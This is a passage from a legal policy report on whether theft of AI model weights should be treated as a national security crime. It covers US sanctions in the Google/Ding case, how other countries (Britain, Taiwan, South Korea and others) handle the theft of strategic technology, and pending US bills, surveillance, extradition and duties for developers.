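MiraclePlus replied that it had never invested in Zhisuan. Huxiu found that the public company register lists Ding as the only shareholder since Zhisuan registered on October 17, 2023, but that the court file in his case contains an investment agreement with MiraclePlus. Perhaps they signed the agreement but never completed the deal, since the FBI searched Ding's home less than two months later. If MiraclePlus never paid, the State Department is wrong about the most important fact in its case against the firm.

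Huxiu says the penalties include an asset freeze, while The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* says only that they may. According to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), the Treasury gave people until January 19, 2027, to end their dealings with some of the listed entities, but allowed no such grace period for Zhisuan.

### China's response

China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and threatened "necessary measures." It said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. On October 26, a week after the sanctions, the ministry published draft rules for punishing foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets.

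National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026) translates the draft. The ministry could restrict an offender's trade and investment, refuse entry to its staff, revoke their work permits and impose fines with no stated maximum. It could act if the infringement endangered China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or posed an "actual threat" to them. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) likens the draft to the American Act because it treats trade secret theft as a national security concern. China had been adding similar powers all year, so the American sanctions may have influenced the draft's timing more than its content.

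The draft sets no standard of evidence or time limit for investigations. But it would let an accused company present a defense during an investigation and apply to have the penalties lifted after it stopped the infringement and paid compensation. The American Act contains neither provision. Comments on the draft were due by November 24.

### Why the acquittal did not prevent the sanctions

The State Department's decision is consistent with Chhabria's ruling. He left the theft convictions in place, and the Act requires a theft but not an intent to help a government. The department had to decide whether the theft threatened the United States, which the jury did not have to consider. Officials also did not have to prove their case to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

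A significant national threat is harder to reconcile with a start-up that never built a product from the documents. The parts of the fact sheet quoted in the press describe the theft and the investment but do not explain the threat. The department could answer that designs for an AI supercomputer are dangerous in a rival country whoever holds them, and that the Act covers likely threats as well as actual ones. This argument is reasonable when applied to the technology but weaker when applied to Ding, because three years after the last upload he was charged over, nobody had publicly shown that anyone in China had used the files.

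The dates are a problem for the department, as they were for the prosecutors. Ding's 2022 uploads came too early for the Act. The last charged upload was in April 2023, and he didn't sign the agreement with MiraclePlus until November, so its investment cannot have helped him copy those files. The department could rely on the files he uploaded or downloaded that December, although Chhabria doubted that the download was a new theft. It could also argue that an incubator provides services to a founder who wants to benefit from a theft he has already committed. The Act's wording gives that argument some support, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

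The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to the Associated Press. So the government is still trying to prove in court that Ding meant to help China's government, although it has already punished his company without that proof.

### How a listed company can object

The Act has no procedure for challenging a listing. MiraclePlus said it received no warning. It was also not a party to Ding's trial, as Huxiu points out, so it had no chance there to dispute the evidence about its investment.

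A listed company can ask the government to reconsider. In August 2026 the Treasury removed the airline Fly Baghdad, which it had listed under a different sanctions program, after an internal reconsideration, according to Xinhua's *U.S. removes sanctions on Iraqi airline, denies easing Iran sanctions* (2026). The airline had been on the list for about two and a half years.

A company can also challenge sanctions in court, but judges usually ask only whether officials stayed within the law and had enough evidence for a reasonable decision. Officials can rely on press reports and hearsay, and can show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company. A Chinese fund with no property or presence in the United States may not be able to claim a constitutional right to a hearing.

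Some companies have still won in court. In 2021 a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon then took the company off the list. Alibaba and the pharmaceutical company WuXi AppTec brought similar suits in June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). MiraclePlus would have serious arguments in court that it never invested and that any investment came too late to support the theft. In October it said it was in talks to have the sanctions lifted.

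### Do the sanctions hurt?

Zhisuan probably has little to lose in the United States. Losing access to American banks may not hurt Operation Zero much either, since it paid Williams in cryptocurrency. Freedom Bunker expects the October penalties to be "more symbolic than crippling," because MiraclePlus operates from Beijing and invests in Chinese start-ups.

The indirect effects on MiraclePlus could be larger. According to Huxiu, the sanctions apply to MiraclePlus's yuan funds but not its dollar funds, and Chinese start-ups can still legally take its money. But foreign investors may leave the dollar funds to be safe, and a start-up with American customers may look for a different backer. Two MiraclePlus portfolio companies, SiliconFlow and AgiBot, were considering share listings in Hong Kong, where potential investors may ask about the sanctions.

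Sanctions add the most to prosecution when they reach a suspect's financial backers. Prosecutors charged only Ding, but the State Department could also penalize those it said had financed him. An investor who meets an engineer promising to replicate Google's data centers now has more reason to ask how he plans to do it. The disadvantage is that ordinary start-up programs also offer seed money, coaching and a chance to meet investors, so a cautious program may reject anyone who has worked for an American AI developer, including people who took nothing.

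Sanctions can also be much faster than a trial, but the government hasn't yet used them that way. In February it imposed them only on the day Williams was sentenced. It listed Zhisuan seven weeks after Ding's sentencing and almost three years after Google discovered the uploads. Waiting gave officials evidence that had already held up in court. If they sanctioned a foreign laboratory within days of a break-in, they would have to rely on their own investigators, and a mistake would be more likely. Even with quick sanctions, the laboratory could keep running the stolen model, because freezing its bank account would not recover the file.

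### The Entity List

For a laboratory that has stolen a model's weights, losing access to chips could be worse than losing access to banks. The Commerce Department can restrict the laboratory's access to chips by adding it to the Entity List, an export blacklist. As CyberScoop explains, a listing adds license requirements for sending certain technologies to the listed company. It does not freeze the company's assets or generally stop Americans from paying it.

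As the Fujian Jinhua case showed, the Commerce Department can add a company to its Entity List without proving that the company stole anything. Officials need only reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. When they added a group of Chinese entities in 2025, one stated aim was to keep advanced computing from the Chinese military.

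A company on the Entity List has fewer ways to challenge its listing than one listed under the 2022 Act, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the ordinary rules for suing federal agencies. It can ask to be removed, but the request goes to Commerce and the other departments that decided to list it.

The Entity List would do little to MiraclePlus, which buys shares rather than chips, or to a laboratory that already has enough chips to run the stolen model. It would matter more to a laboratory that wanted to serve millions of users or train a successor. Under the 2022 Act, the president can choose an Entity List entry as one of the five penalties and cut off a laboratory's chips and banking at the same time.

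## How do other countries classify the theft of strategic technology?

The United Kingdom, Taiwan and South Korea now punish some trade secret theft under laws that protect the country as well as the owner. Some offenses of this kind are beneficiary-based, in which a theft becomes a security crime because of whom the thief was helping, usually a foreign state. The British, Australian and Canadian offenses work this way, as does American economic espionage. Others are list-based, in which a theft becomes a security crime because the government has listed the stolen technology. South Korea and Taiwan use lists, but their prosecutors must also show a connection with a foreign country.

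An offense defined by who benefits from the theft can cover the weights of an unreleased AI model without mentioning AI, because the weights are a trade secret. An offense defined by a list of protected technologies covers the weights only if officials have listed them, and neither South Korea nor Taiwan seems to have done so by name.

### The British offense

Section 2 of the UK's *National Security Act 2023* makes it a crime to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret without authorization, if the thief has a specified link to a foreign power. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the theft harmed the country. Hall (2025), a barrister whom the Home Secretary appointed to review how the law works, explains in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* that the government considered this kind of theft harmful in itself.

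As an example of the crime, the government describes an employee who gives a secret about sensitive AI technology to someone working for a foreign power. Unreleased weights fit the Act's definition of a trade secret because experts in the field cannot get them, and they would lose commercial value if those experts could.

The British definition protects careless owners more than the American one does. The secret must be something the owner could reasonably be expected to take measures to protect, "whether or not it is actually subject to such measures". Someone who copied weights from an unprotected server for a foreign government could therefore be guilty in Britain, even though American law would not treat the weights as a trade secret.

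The Act also applies to some thefts committed entirely abroad, as long as a British company, citizen or resident holds the secret. A foreign intelligence officer who copies a British developer's weights from a data center in Norway therefore commits the offense, but American trade secret law may not cover the same theft from an American developer. If the thief acts in the United Kingdom, the owner's nationality doesn't matter.

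### Two ways to meet the foreign power condition

The Act calls the required link the "foreign power condition", and prosecutors can prove it in two ways. They can show that the thief acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, for example because a government directed, funded or collaborated in the theft. The connection can run through one or more companies. Or they can show that the thief intended to benefit a foreign power, even if that power knew nothing about the theft. In that case they do not have to identify the country, which makes it easier to prosecute someone who plans to offer a secret to several governments.

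Under British law, a foreign power can be a government or one of its agencies, an authority that runs a region, or a governing political party. The Chinese Communist Party therefore counts, but a state-owned company does not. According to Hall, the government left such companies out deliberately. American law is broader because it can treat such a company as a foreign instrumentality. If a thief sold weights to a state-owned laboratory, British prosecutors would have to show that the laboratory was acting for the state or that the thief intended to benefit the state itself.

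A bill that reached the House of Lords in June 2026 narrows this gap. The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a power for ministers to designate organizations involved in hostile activity linked to a foreign power, such as a state-backed company that facilitates espionage. Stealing a trade secret for a designated organization would count the same as stealing it for a government. Parliament appears to have passed the bill, since CrimeLine's legal reference entry, *The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*, now lists it as an Act. Ministers would use the new power to list recipients rather than technologies, and it would not help against a laboratory they had not yet designated when the theft took place.

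### What a thief ought to know

A person commits the British offense only if she knows, or ought reasonably to know from other facts she knows, that she has no authorization. If prosecutors say she was working for a foreign power, they must show by the same test that she knew or ought to have known that too.

Suppose a consultancy that is a front for a foreign intelligence service pays an engineer to explain how her employer's model works, and later asks her for the weights. She knows that it pays in cash, insists on disappearing messages and never mentions other clients. A jury could decide that a reasonable person who knew those facts would have realized who was behind it, and convict her even if she did not realize it herself. In the United States, prosecutors would instead have to prove knowledge or intent.

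Hall worries about people whom foreign agents dupe, such as a man who buys binoculars for a business contact, supposedly for birdwatching near a military airfield, and never works out their real purpose. The government tried to protect such people by adding the words about other facts they knew. Hall doubts that this worked, because the word "reasonably" still lets a jury judge them by what others would have realized. He expects prosecutors not to charge most of them. If they do, he thinks Parliament may need to delete "reasonably" or create a defense for people who suspected nothing.

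This lower standard does not apply to a thief who acts on his own initiative. Prosecutors must prove that he intended to benefit a foreign power, while American law also covers a thief who knows that a foreign government will benefit. The difference may be small in practice, because English juries can sometimes infer that a defendant intended a result if he knew it was virtually certain.

### Could weights count as protected information in Britain?

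British prosecutors may also be able to use section 1 of the Act, the main spying offense, which carries up to life in prison. It covers "protected information", which is information that someone restricts access to in order to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The person restricting access does not have to be an official. Hall gives the example of a scientist who restricts access to a process with a military application.

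This differs greatly from the American Espionage Act, which courts have applied to secrets the government keeps. A model's weights might be protected information if the developer restricts access to them because the model could help someone build a biological weapon. They probably would not be if the developer only wants to protect its revenue, unless people would reasonably expect restrictions on security grounds anyway. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the thief knew, or ought to have known, that his purpose was prejudicial to the country. Nobody appears to have tested this reading in a case about private AI technology.

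### How Britain has used the law

No conviction under section 2 seems to have been reported by early December 2026, though prosecutors have brought cases under other parts of the Act. In *Two men charged with National Security Act offence*, the Crown Prosecution Service announced that two men accused of gathering information on targets for Iran had been charged with assisting a foreign intelligence service. Teddy Young, a Royal Navy sailor, is charged with obtaining protected information and preparing to disclose it, according to LBC's *Royal Navy sailor accused of spying for foreign power*.

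A prosecutor needs the attorney general's consent to bring these charges, which is one reason to expect few of them. Outsiders cannot count investigations that end without a charge, because the government publishes no regular statistics on the use of the Act. Hall recommended that the government set a date for publishing them.

The University of Cambridge warns staff on its *National Security Act 2023* page that the law could affect their research, collaborations and commercial work, and directs them to a briefing on working with partners abroad. Foreign funding is not a crime by itself. To commit the offence, a researcher must also share a secret without permission. But Hall points out that the foreign power condition is "all that stands between" business rivals or journalists and a national security prosecution. A journalist who receives leaked company files from a source close to a foreign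 government might have to consider that condition.

### Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada also have beneficiary-based offenses. Australia added its offense to the Criminal Code in 2018. A person who dishonestly takes or discloses a trade secret faces up to 15 years in prison if a foreign government principal, which can be a state-owned company, directs, funds or supervises the conduct, or if the person acts on its behalf or in collaboration with it. The offense does not cover a thief who merely hopes to please a foreign government. Canada's offense carries up to ten years and covers theft for the benefit of a foreign state or a company it controls, but prosecutors must also prove harm to Canada's economic interests, international relations, defense or security. Canadian police laid the first charge under it in 2022, against a battery researcher at the utility Hydro-Québec, more than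 twenty years after Canada created the offense. Neither law mentions AI models, but unreleased weights should qualify as trade secrets under both if the owner took reasonable steps to protect them.

### China

Since March 2021, Article 219-1 of China's Criminal Law has made it a specific offense to steal, buy or illegally provide commercial secrets for a foreign institution, organization or individual. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or longer in serious cases. The recipient need not have any connection to a government. The article would cover an engineer who sent a Chinese developer's unreleased weights to a start-up in California, whereas the American economic espionage law would not cover one who sent an American developer's weights to a Chinese start-up with no government ties. Chinese officials can also treat commercial data as a state secret. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced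 Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over a database of oil wells, which his supporters said officials had classified only after he arranged its sale.

### Taiwan's list

Taiwan's legislature created two offenses in May 2022 that cover trade secrets about "national core key technologies". The first, economic espionage, applies to anyone who steals, uses or discloses such a secret for a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or hostile foreign forces. It carries five to twelve years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million (about $160,000 to $3.2 million), according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). The second applies to secrets meant for use outside Taiwan, regardless of who benefits, and carries three to ten years in prison, according to Tech Observer.

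The listed technologies are those whose loss to foreigners would significantly damage Taiwan's security, industrial competitiveness or economic development, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). Po-Chien Chen, a lawyer quoted in Jones Day's *Taiwan's Enhanced Trade Secret Restrictions and Stricter Penalties* (2023), calls ordinary trade secrets and listed technologies "totally different things", because information qualifies as a trade secret based on its value and its owner's precautions, while the government chooses which technologies to list. The two categories still overlap, since both new offenses concern trade secrets.

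Prosecutors could not use the law until the government published the list, which took more than a year and a half. A small political party complained about the delay at a news conference, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. In December 2023, officials announced a list of 22 technologies in defense, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security, which included advanced chip manufacturing but not AI models. Someone who stole model weights from a Taiwanese developer for China could therefore escape both offenses unless officials had since added the technology or the stolen files contained something else on the list.

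One commentary in the Taipei Times (2022) accepted that Taiwan needed the law but warned that it might restrict scientists and technology companies. Another, in the Taipei Times (2023), objected that economic espionage carries a longer sentence than some forms of treason for China, one of which has a maximum of seven years under another article of the same Act.

### The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometer process

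Taiwan's first major case under the amendments involved a company from Japan, a friendly country. Chen Li-ming left Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co (TSMC), the world's largest contract chip maker, for a marketing job at the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which makes chip manufacturing equipment. He then asked former colleagues for information about TSMC's 2-nanometer process, its most advanced, so that his new employer could win more equipment orders from TSMC.

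In August 2023 Chen met one of them, Wu Ping-chun, in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a file of secrets about the process on his work laptop, according to the court's summary in Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft*. Courthouse News' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* reports that Chen photographed and copied TSMC material and passed it on. The amendments were not yet in force then, so the national security convictions are presumably for later copying.

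On April 27, 2026, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court convicted Chen of violating the National Security Act and of other offenses. Taiwan News lists the sentences:

| Defendant | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, formerly of TSMC, then Tokyo Electron | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh, TSMC engineer | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun, TSMC engineer | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping, TSMC engineer | 2 years |
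| Lu I-yin, Tokyo Electron employee | 10 months, suspended, and a payment of NT$1 million |
| Tokyo Electron | Fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended for three years |

The case was the first against a company under the Act, and the defendants could appeal, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Ko's two-year sentence is below the normal minimum for either new offense, so the court must have reduced it or convicted him of something else.

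The court found that Chen had acted to improve his own job performance, according to AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026). That motive would have made economic espionage almost impossible to prove in the United States, because the intended beneficiaries were Chen and a private company. In Taiwan he received ten years because he had taken a listed technology. The threat to national security is debatable, since he was trying to sell machines to the victim. The best argument that there was one is that Tokyo Electron also supplies TSMC's rivals, so the secrets could have reached them.

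### South Korea's national core technologies

South Korea's main law on technology leaks covers more than theft. It aims to stop important technology from reaching foreigners without the government's knowledge, according to CSET's English translation, *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023). The industry minister designates "national core technologies" after consulting a committee of representatives from industry, universities and research institutes. The law firm Shin & Kim reports that the minister added three in May 2025.

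The list mostly covers industries such as semiconductors, displays, shipbuilding and cars, and it does not appear to name model weights. Designs for an AI chip would be more likely to qualify. The minister could add AI models by public notice, without new legislation.

The owner of a listed technology also has duties. Amendments that the National Assembly passed in December 2024 let officials require an organization to have its technology assessed, and oblige it to register if it holds a core technology, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*. In this respect the Korean law resembles export control more than theft law, since a company can violate it over technology that the company itself developed and owns.

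Companies do not always know whether the law applies to them. Suppliers of materials, parts and equipment have been paying law firms to find out, according to Asia Business Daily's *Both Technology "Exports" and "Leakage" Now Go Through Law Firms*. AI software developers would face the same uncertainty if officials listed a broad category such as "advanced models".

### From purpose to knowledge

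South Korean prosecutors used to have to prove that a defendant took a core technology in order to use it abroad or let someone else use it there. An engineer who took files to a new job in China could say he wanted them as a reference or a record of his own work. A lawmaker quoted in Asia Business Daily's *National Core Technologies Leaked in 49 Cases* said the difficulty of proving criminal intent had limited efforts to prevent leaks.

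Since July 22, 2025, South Korean prosecutors have only had to prove that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad. Bloomin Global's *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025) describes this as a move from "intent-based" to "knowledge-based" offenses. The engineer who wanted reference material for his new job in China would now have a much weaker defense, because he would know he was going to use it there. The maximum fine for leaking a core technology abroad also rose from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million), and the minimum prison term is three years.

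The police started a 100-day crackdown two days after the change. They had counted a record 27 cases of overseas leaks in 2024 and eight in the first half of 2025, according to Financial News' *National Police Agency, 100-Day Intensive Crackdown* (2025). Because these figures count police cases rather than convictions, they cannot show whether the new standard has made leaks easier to prove in court.

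### Sentences in South Korea

Before the recent changes, South Korean courts often acquitted people accused of leaking technology or gave them suspended sentences. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, examined the 33 first-instance judgments under the technology law in 2021. Courts acquitted in 20 cases, suspended the prison term in nine, imposed fines in two and sent defendants to prison in two. The federation wanted heavier punishment, but the acquittals could equally mean that prosecutors brought weak cases or that the definition of protected technology was unclear.

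Korea's Sentencing Commission then raised its recommended sentences. The standard range for taking a trade secret abroad rose from 1–3.5 years to 1.5–5 years, according to Managing IP's *Safeguarding proprietary information in Korea*. The commission also wrote separate standards for core technologies. A Korean judge's starting range therefore depends on the kind of technology and whether it left the country, while an American judge starts with the owner's financial loss.

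Some recent sentences have been much longer. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking memory chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. A former SK hynix employee who printed thousands of pages before joining Huawei received 18 months at her first trial, and an appeals court raised this to five years. Both cases began before the law replaced its purpose requirement with a knowledge requirement, so the longer sentences did not result from that change.

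South Korea has since added a second way to prosecute technology theft. Its espionage offense used to cover only spying for an enemy state, in practice North Korea, but lawmakers have amended the Criminal Act to include spying for other foreign countries. According to the law firm Hwawoo, the country's intelligence service plans to treat leaks of sensitive information as serious espionage cases. Hwawoo advises companies to work out in advance which of several overlapping laws protects each kind of information they hold. It remains uncertain whether a private company's model weights could count as a secret under the espionage offense.

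### Comparing the two designs

| Country | What makes it a security crime | Prison term | Are private model weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Acting for a foreign power or intending to benefit one | Up to 14 years | Yes, as trade secrets |
| Australia | Acting for, with or under the direction of a foreign government principal | Up to 15 years | Yes, as trade secrets |
| Canada | Benefit to a foreign state or a company it controls, plus harm to Canada | Up to 10 years | Yes, as trade secrets |
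| China | Any foreign recipient | Up to 5 years; longer in serious cases | Yes, as commercial secrets |
| Taiwan | A listed technology, plus a foreign beneficiary or intended use abroad | 5–12 years, or 3–10 years for use abroad | Only if listed |
| South Korea | A listed technology, plus knowledge that it will be used abroad | At least 3 years | Only if listed |

A list of protected technologies can spare prosecutors from proving that a thief intended to benefit a foreign government. American cases most often fail on that element, and the TSMC case shows how much easier a conviction can be without it. But South Korea's record before 2025 shows that a list helps little if prosecutors must still prove a purpose that defendants can easily deny.

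Laws based on lists also punish people whose theft may have little to do with national security, and they burden the owners of the technology. Lists work best for technologies that engineers can describe precisely and that change slowly, such as a method of making chips below a certain size. Model weights change every time a developer retrains the model, and officials would need a rule for deciding which models to cover, such as the computing threshold in the former American export control. A thief might then reasonably claim not to have known whether the rule covered a particular model.

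Beneficiary-based offenses avoid this problem because they apply to a new technology as soon as it becomes a trade secret, but the foreign link they require is hard to prove. Britain has made it easier to prove than the United States has, at least against people whom a foreign power recruits, but the British offense is so new and so rarely used that nobody knows how juries will apply it.

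## What would change if model theft became a national security offense?

The effect would depend on how Congress wrote the offense. If the new offense were more serious but had the same elements, prosecutors would still have to prove whom the thief meant to help and would still lose cases like Ding's. If Congress removed that requirement, prosecutors would win more cases, but some of the people they convicted would have no connection with spying. Congress does not appear to have passed any of the bills described here by early December 2026, and pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

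### What Congress is considering

The proposal closest to reclassification is the Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act. Senators John Cornyn and Tom Cotton introduced it in July 2026, and Representative John Moolenaar introduced a matching bill in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the government-control test for a foreign instrumentality, but a company would also count as one if it is "domiciled in a covered nation, as defined in section 4872 of title 10". The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Cornyn, Cotton Introduce Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act* (2026) lists those nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In early September the Senate version was still with the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5024 (119th) Full Analysis*.

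Under the bill, prosecutors would not have to prove a Chinese company's ties to its government. Cornyn said this would spare them "the burden of proving the obvious", because in his view no Chinese company is truly private. According to IANS's *US bill targets Chinese firms in espionage cases*, China has consistently denied that its companies operate as extensions of the state. Chinese law does require companies to help the intelligence services, which supports Cornyn's view, but a duty to help when asked does not amount to control. The bill would turn a general suspicion into a legal definition, so a defendant could not rebut it with evidence about the company she worked for.

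The sponsors are right that prosecutors struggle to prove the elements that separate economic espionage from theft, as nearly three decades of cases show (Ritti, 2026, *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*). But a company's ties to its government were not always the missing element. Prosecutors failed to prove that Hanjuan Jin would give Motorola's documents to her Chinese employer at all, or that Fujian Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, and the bill would not have solved either problem.

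Representative Harrigan's bill, the *Foreign Adversary Federal Offense Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would instead raise the penalties for economic espionage committed to advance the interests of the same four countries. The offender would face a fine of up to $5 million or be "imprisoned not less than 10 years and not more than 15 years, or both". The official title refers to mandatory minimum penalties, but the "or" before "imprisoned" would let a judge impose only a fine.

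The maximum sentence would rise to 20 years for severe harm, which the bill defines as passing on nonpublic information about critical infrastructure that could help someone disable or destroy it. A model's weights would rarely meet this definition because they are not information about infrastructure such as a power grid, even if the model could help someone attack one.

Most of the other bills concern distillation and rely on sanctions, export controls or cooperation. The advocacy group FDD Action, which published *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), supports Representative Huizenga's bill. The bill mentions model weights in its opening statement of opinion, but its definition of an attack refers to "such querying", so it would not cover an employee who copies the weights.

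In August, Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues introduced the BLADE Act, which would publicly identify foreign distillers and authorize export controls and financial sanctions against them, according to his office's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). A House bill, *H.R. 1486* (2025), would impose sanctions for economic or industrial espionage by companies from adversary countries.

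Security researchers have mostly asked for similar measures. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the government consider sanctioning DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax under the 2022 trade secrets Act. The Center for Data Innovation replies that a laboratory with state backing may accept sanctions and carry on. It says the more important gap is the lack of any regular system for sharing intelligence with the developers under attack. The White House has promised to share such intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web.

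### What prosecutors would have to prove

An example can show what a new offense would and would not change. A Chinese-born engineer who is a permanent resident of the United States works for an American developer. In March, while negotiating a job at a privately owned start-up in Shanghai, she copies the weights of an unreleased model to a private account. She joins the start-up in June, and in November it offers the model to a Chinese state research institute.

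Under present law, prosecutors could easily prove theft of trade secrets. It would be harder to prove that the copying in March was economic espionage, because she was thinking of the start-up at the time and nobody had mentioned the institute. If she personally sent the institute a copy in November, prosecutors could charge that transfer as a separate act.

Under the Stop PRC bill, the start-up would be a foreign instrumentality in March. Economic espionage would then be slightly easier to prove than theft, because it has fewer other elements. But if the start-up were in Singapore and the institute secretly funded it, the bill would not help prosecutors, who would have to prove the funding. If the company were the Shanghai subsidiary of an American carmaker, the bill would treat it as an instrument of the Chinese state.

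### Penalties and time limits

The engineer's maximum sentence would rise from 10 to 15 years per count. Even if Congress passed both bills, Harrigan's ten-year minimum would apply only if prosecutors also showed that she acted to advance China's interests, and a job at a private start-up does not prove that. His bill would also make offenders ineligible for supervised release, the period of supervision after prison, so the authorities would have less control over the engineer once she got out.

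Prosecutors might also get more time to bring charges, since they normally have five years for a federal crime but ten for most Espionage Act offenses. In August, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner proposed ten years for export control cases, arguing that smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. A longer limit would help most with hacks that developers discover late. It would not have mattered in Ding's case, since prosecutors charged him less than two years after his first upload.

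### Surveillance

Some people favor a security offense because they expect it to involve intelligence agencies earlier. Investigators can already ask a judge for permission to tap a suspect's phone if they have probable cause to believe the suspect is committing a trade secret crime. Congress added these crimes to the list of wiretap offenses in 1996.

Agents can also seek a surveillance order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, from a court that meets in secret. To target a citizen or permanent resident, they must show probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power, which in a case like this would mean knowingly gathering intelligence for one. A job offer from a private start-up would not be enough. The Stop PRC bill would not change this, because the surveillance law has its own definition of a foreign power.

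Congress could widen that definition too, but agents already make serious mistakes under the current one. In 2015 prosecutors accused Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist and American citizen, of sending restricted technology to China. They dropped the case within months, after other physicists explained that his emails described a different device. Xi sued, alleging that the FBI had unlawfully searched his communications, and in 2023 an appeals court revived part of his suit.

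Earlier involvement also depends on someone noticing the theft. Ding copied files for almost a year without Google's monitoring catching him, and intelligence agencies do not normally watch a company's internal network. Adams and Brown recount that the Justice and Commerce departments set up a joint strike force on sensitive technology in February 2023, ten months before Google discovered anything. A bill to make it easier for developers and researchers to exchange warnings would address the problem more directly. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced one in July, according to Schiff's office in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

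### Keeping secrets in court

A trial could expose the developer's secrets. Section 1835 of the criminal code requires a judge in a trade secret case to issue whatever orders are necessary to protect them. Before allowing any disclosure, the judge must let the owner explain under seal why the information should stay confidential, and the government can immediately appeal an order to disclose it. In the engineer's case, a judge might let a defense expert compare the two weights files on an isolated computer. The jurors could understand that the files match without seeing the weights.

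The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets out a stricter process. The defense must give notice of any classified information it expects to reveal. The judge decides in a closed hearing whether the information is relevant, and can allow prosecutors to substitute a summary that would let the defendant defend herself about as well. If the attorney general still refuses to disclose something the defense needs, the judge can dismiss the charge.

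The 1980 Act applies to classified information whatever the charge, so calling model theft a national security offense would not bring a company's weights under it. Prosecutors in an ordinary economic espionage trial can already use the Act to protect an intercepted message from the Chinese institute.

If officials found a legal basis for classifying the weights, the developer would lose some control over the prosecution. Section 1835 gives the owner a chance to be heard, but under the 1980 Act the government decides what it is willing to reveal, and it might drop a case that the developer wanted to continue.

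### Extradition

If the engineer stays in Shanghai, a new charge will not bring her back, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Reformers can answer that thieves can be arrested when they travel, as Xu Yanjun was in Belgium. But a security charge could make it harder to extradite someone arrested in a third country.

Many extradition treaties make an exception for political offenses. Courts have traditionally put treason, sedition and espionage in this category because they are crimes against a state, whereas theft injures a private owner. If the engineer were arrested in Europe on a charge of stealing from a company, she could hardly call the offense political, but her lawyers could at least argue that the exception applied if the charge were an offense against American national security.

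Whether that argument would succeed depends on the country. Belgium extradited Xu even though the charges included economic espionage. In 2021 a London judge held that Julian Assange could not use the exception against Espionage Act charges, because Parliament had left it out of Britain's extradition law.

American courts also read the political offense exception narrowly when another country requests extradition. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Extradition For Al Qaeda In Iraq-Linked Killings* describes an August 2026 ruling that a man wanted in Iraq for murdering two police officers could not invoke the exception, because the killings were international terrorism. That reasoning would not help prosecutors much in a model theft case, since copying a file is not terrorism.

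Charging model theft as an export offense could make extradition harder. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and a country that does not restrict exports of model weights might refuse to extradite someone for exporting them. When the United States sought Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, from Canada over business with Iran, it relied on a fraud charge. A Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that the fraud charge met this requirement, although Canada did not have the same sanctions.

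Prosecutors could avoid both difficulties by requesting the engineer's extradition for theft or computer fraud. But they could then normally try her only for the crimes for which the other country had approved extradition, so the new security charge would be of no use.

### Duties for developers and their staff

Unlike a harsher penalty for thieves, a list of protected technologies or a license rule could impose many duties on the companies that develop AI models. A developer might have to identify which of its models the rule covers, separate their weights from ordinary files, keep records of access and report losses. Some of these precautions would be useful even if nobody went to court, and they may be the best argument for this kind of reform. But Congress could require them directly, without changing the definition of any crime.

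Export rules would affect hiring too. The law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export to her home country, so a developer may need a license before letting a Chinese or Indian researcher handle the weights. Permanent residents are exempt, so the developer would have needed no license for the engineer in the example, and Google would have needed none for Ding after 2021.

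Companies can also go too far in trying to comply. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had required permanent residents to show foreign passports as part of its export compliance checks. An AI developer that feared a national security investigation would be similarly tempted to avoid hiring foreigners, even those it could lawfully employ.

If the reform brought weights under the Espionage Act, employees would also face its penalties for gross negligence. An administrator who left the model on an unprotected server could go to prison, while today she would probably only lose her job.

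### Publication and open models

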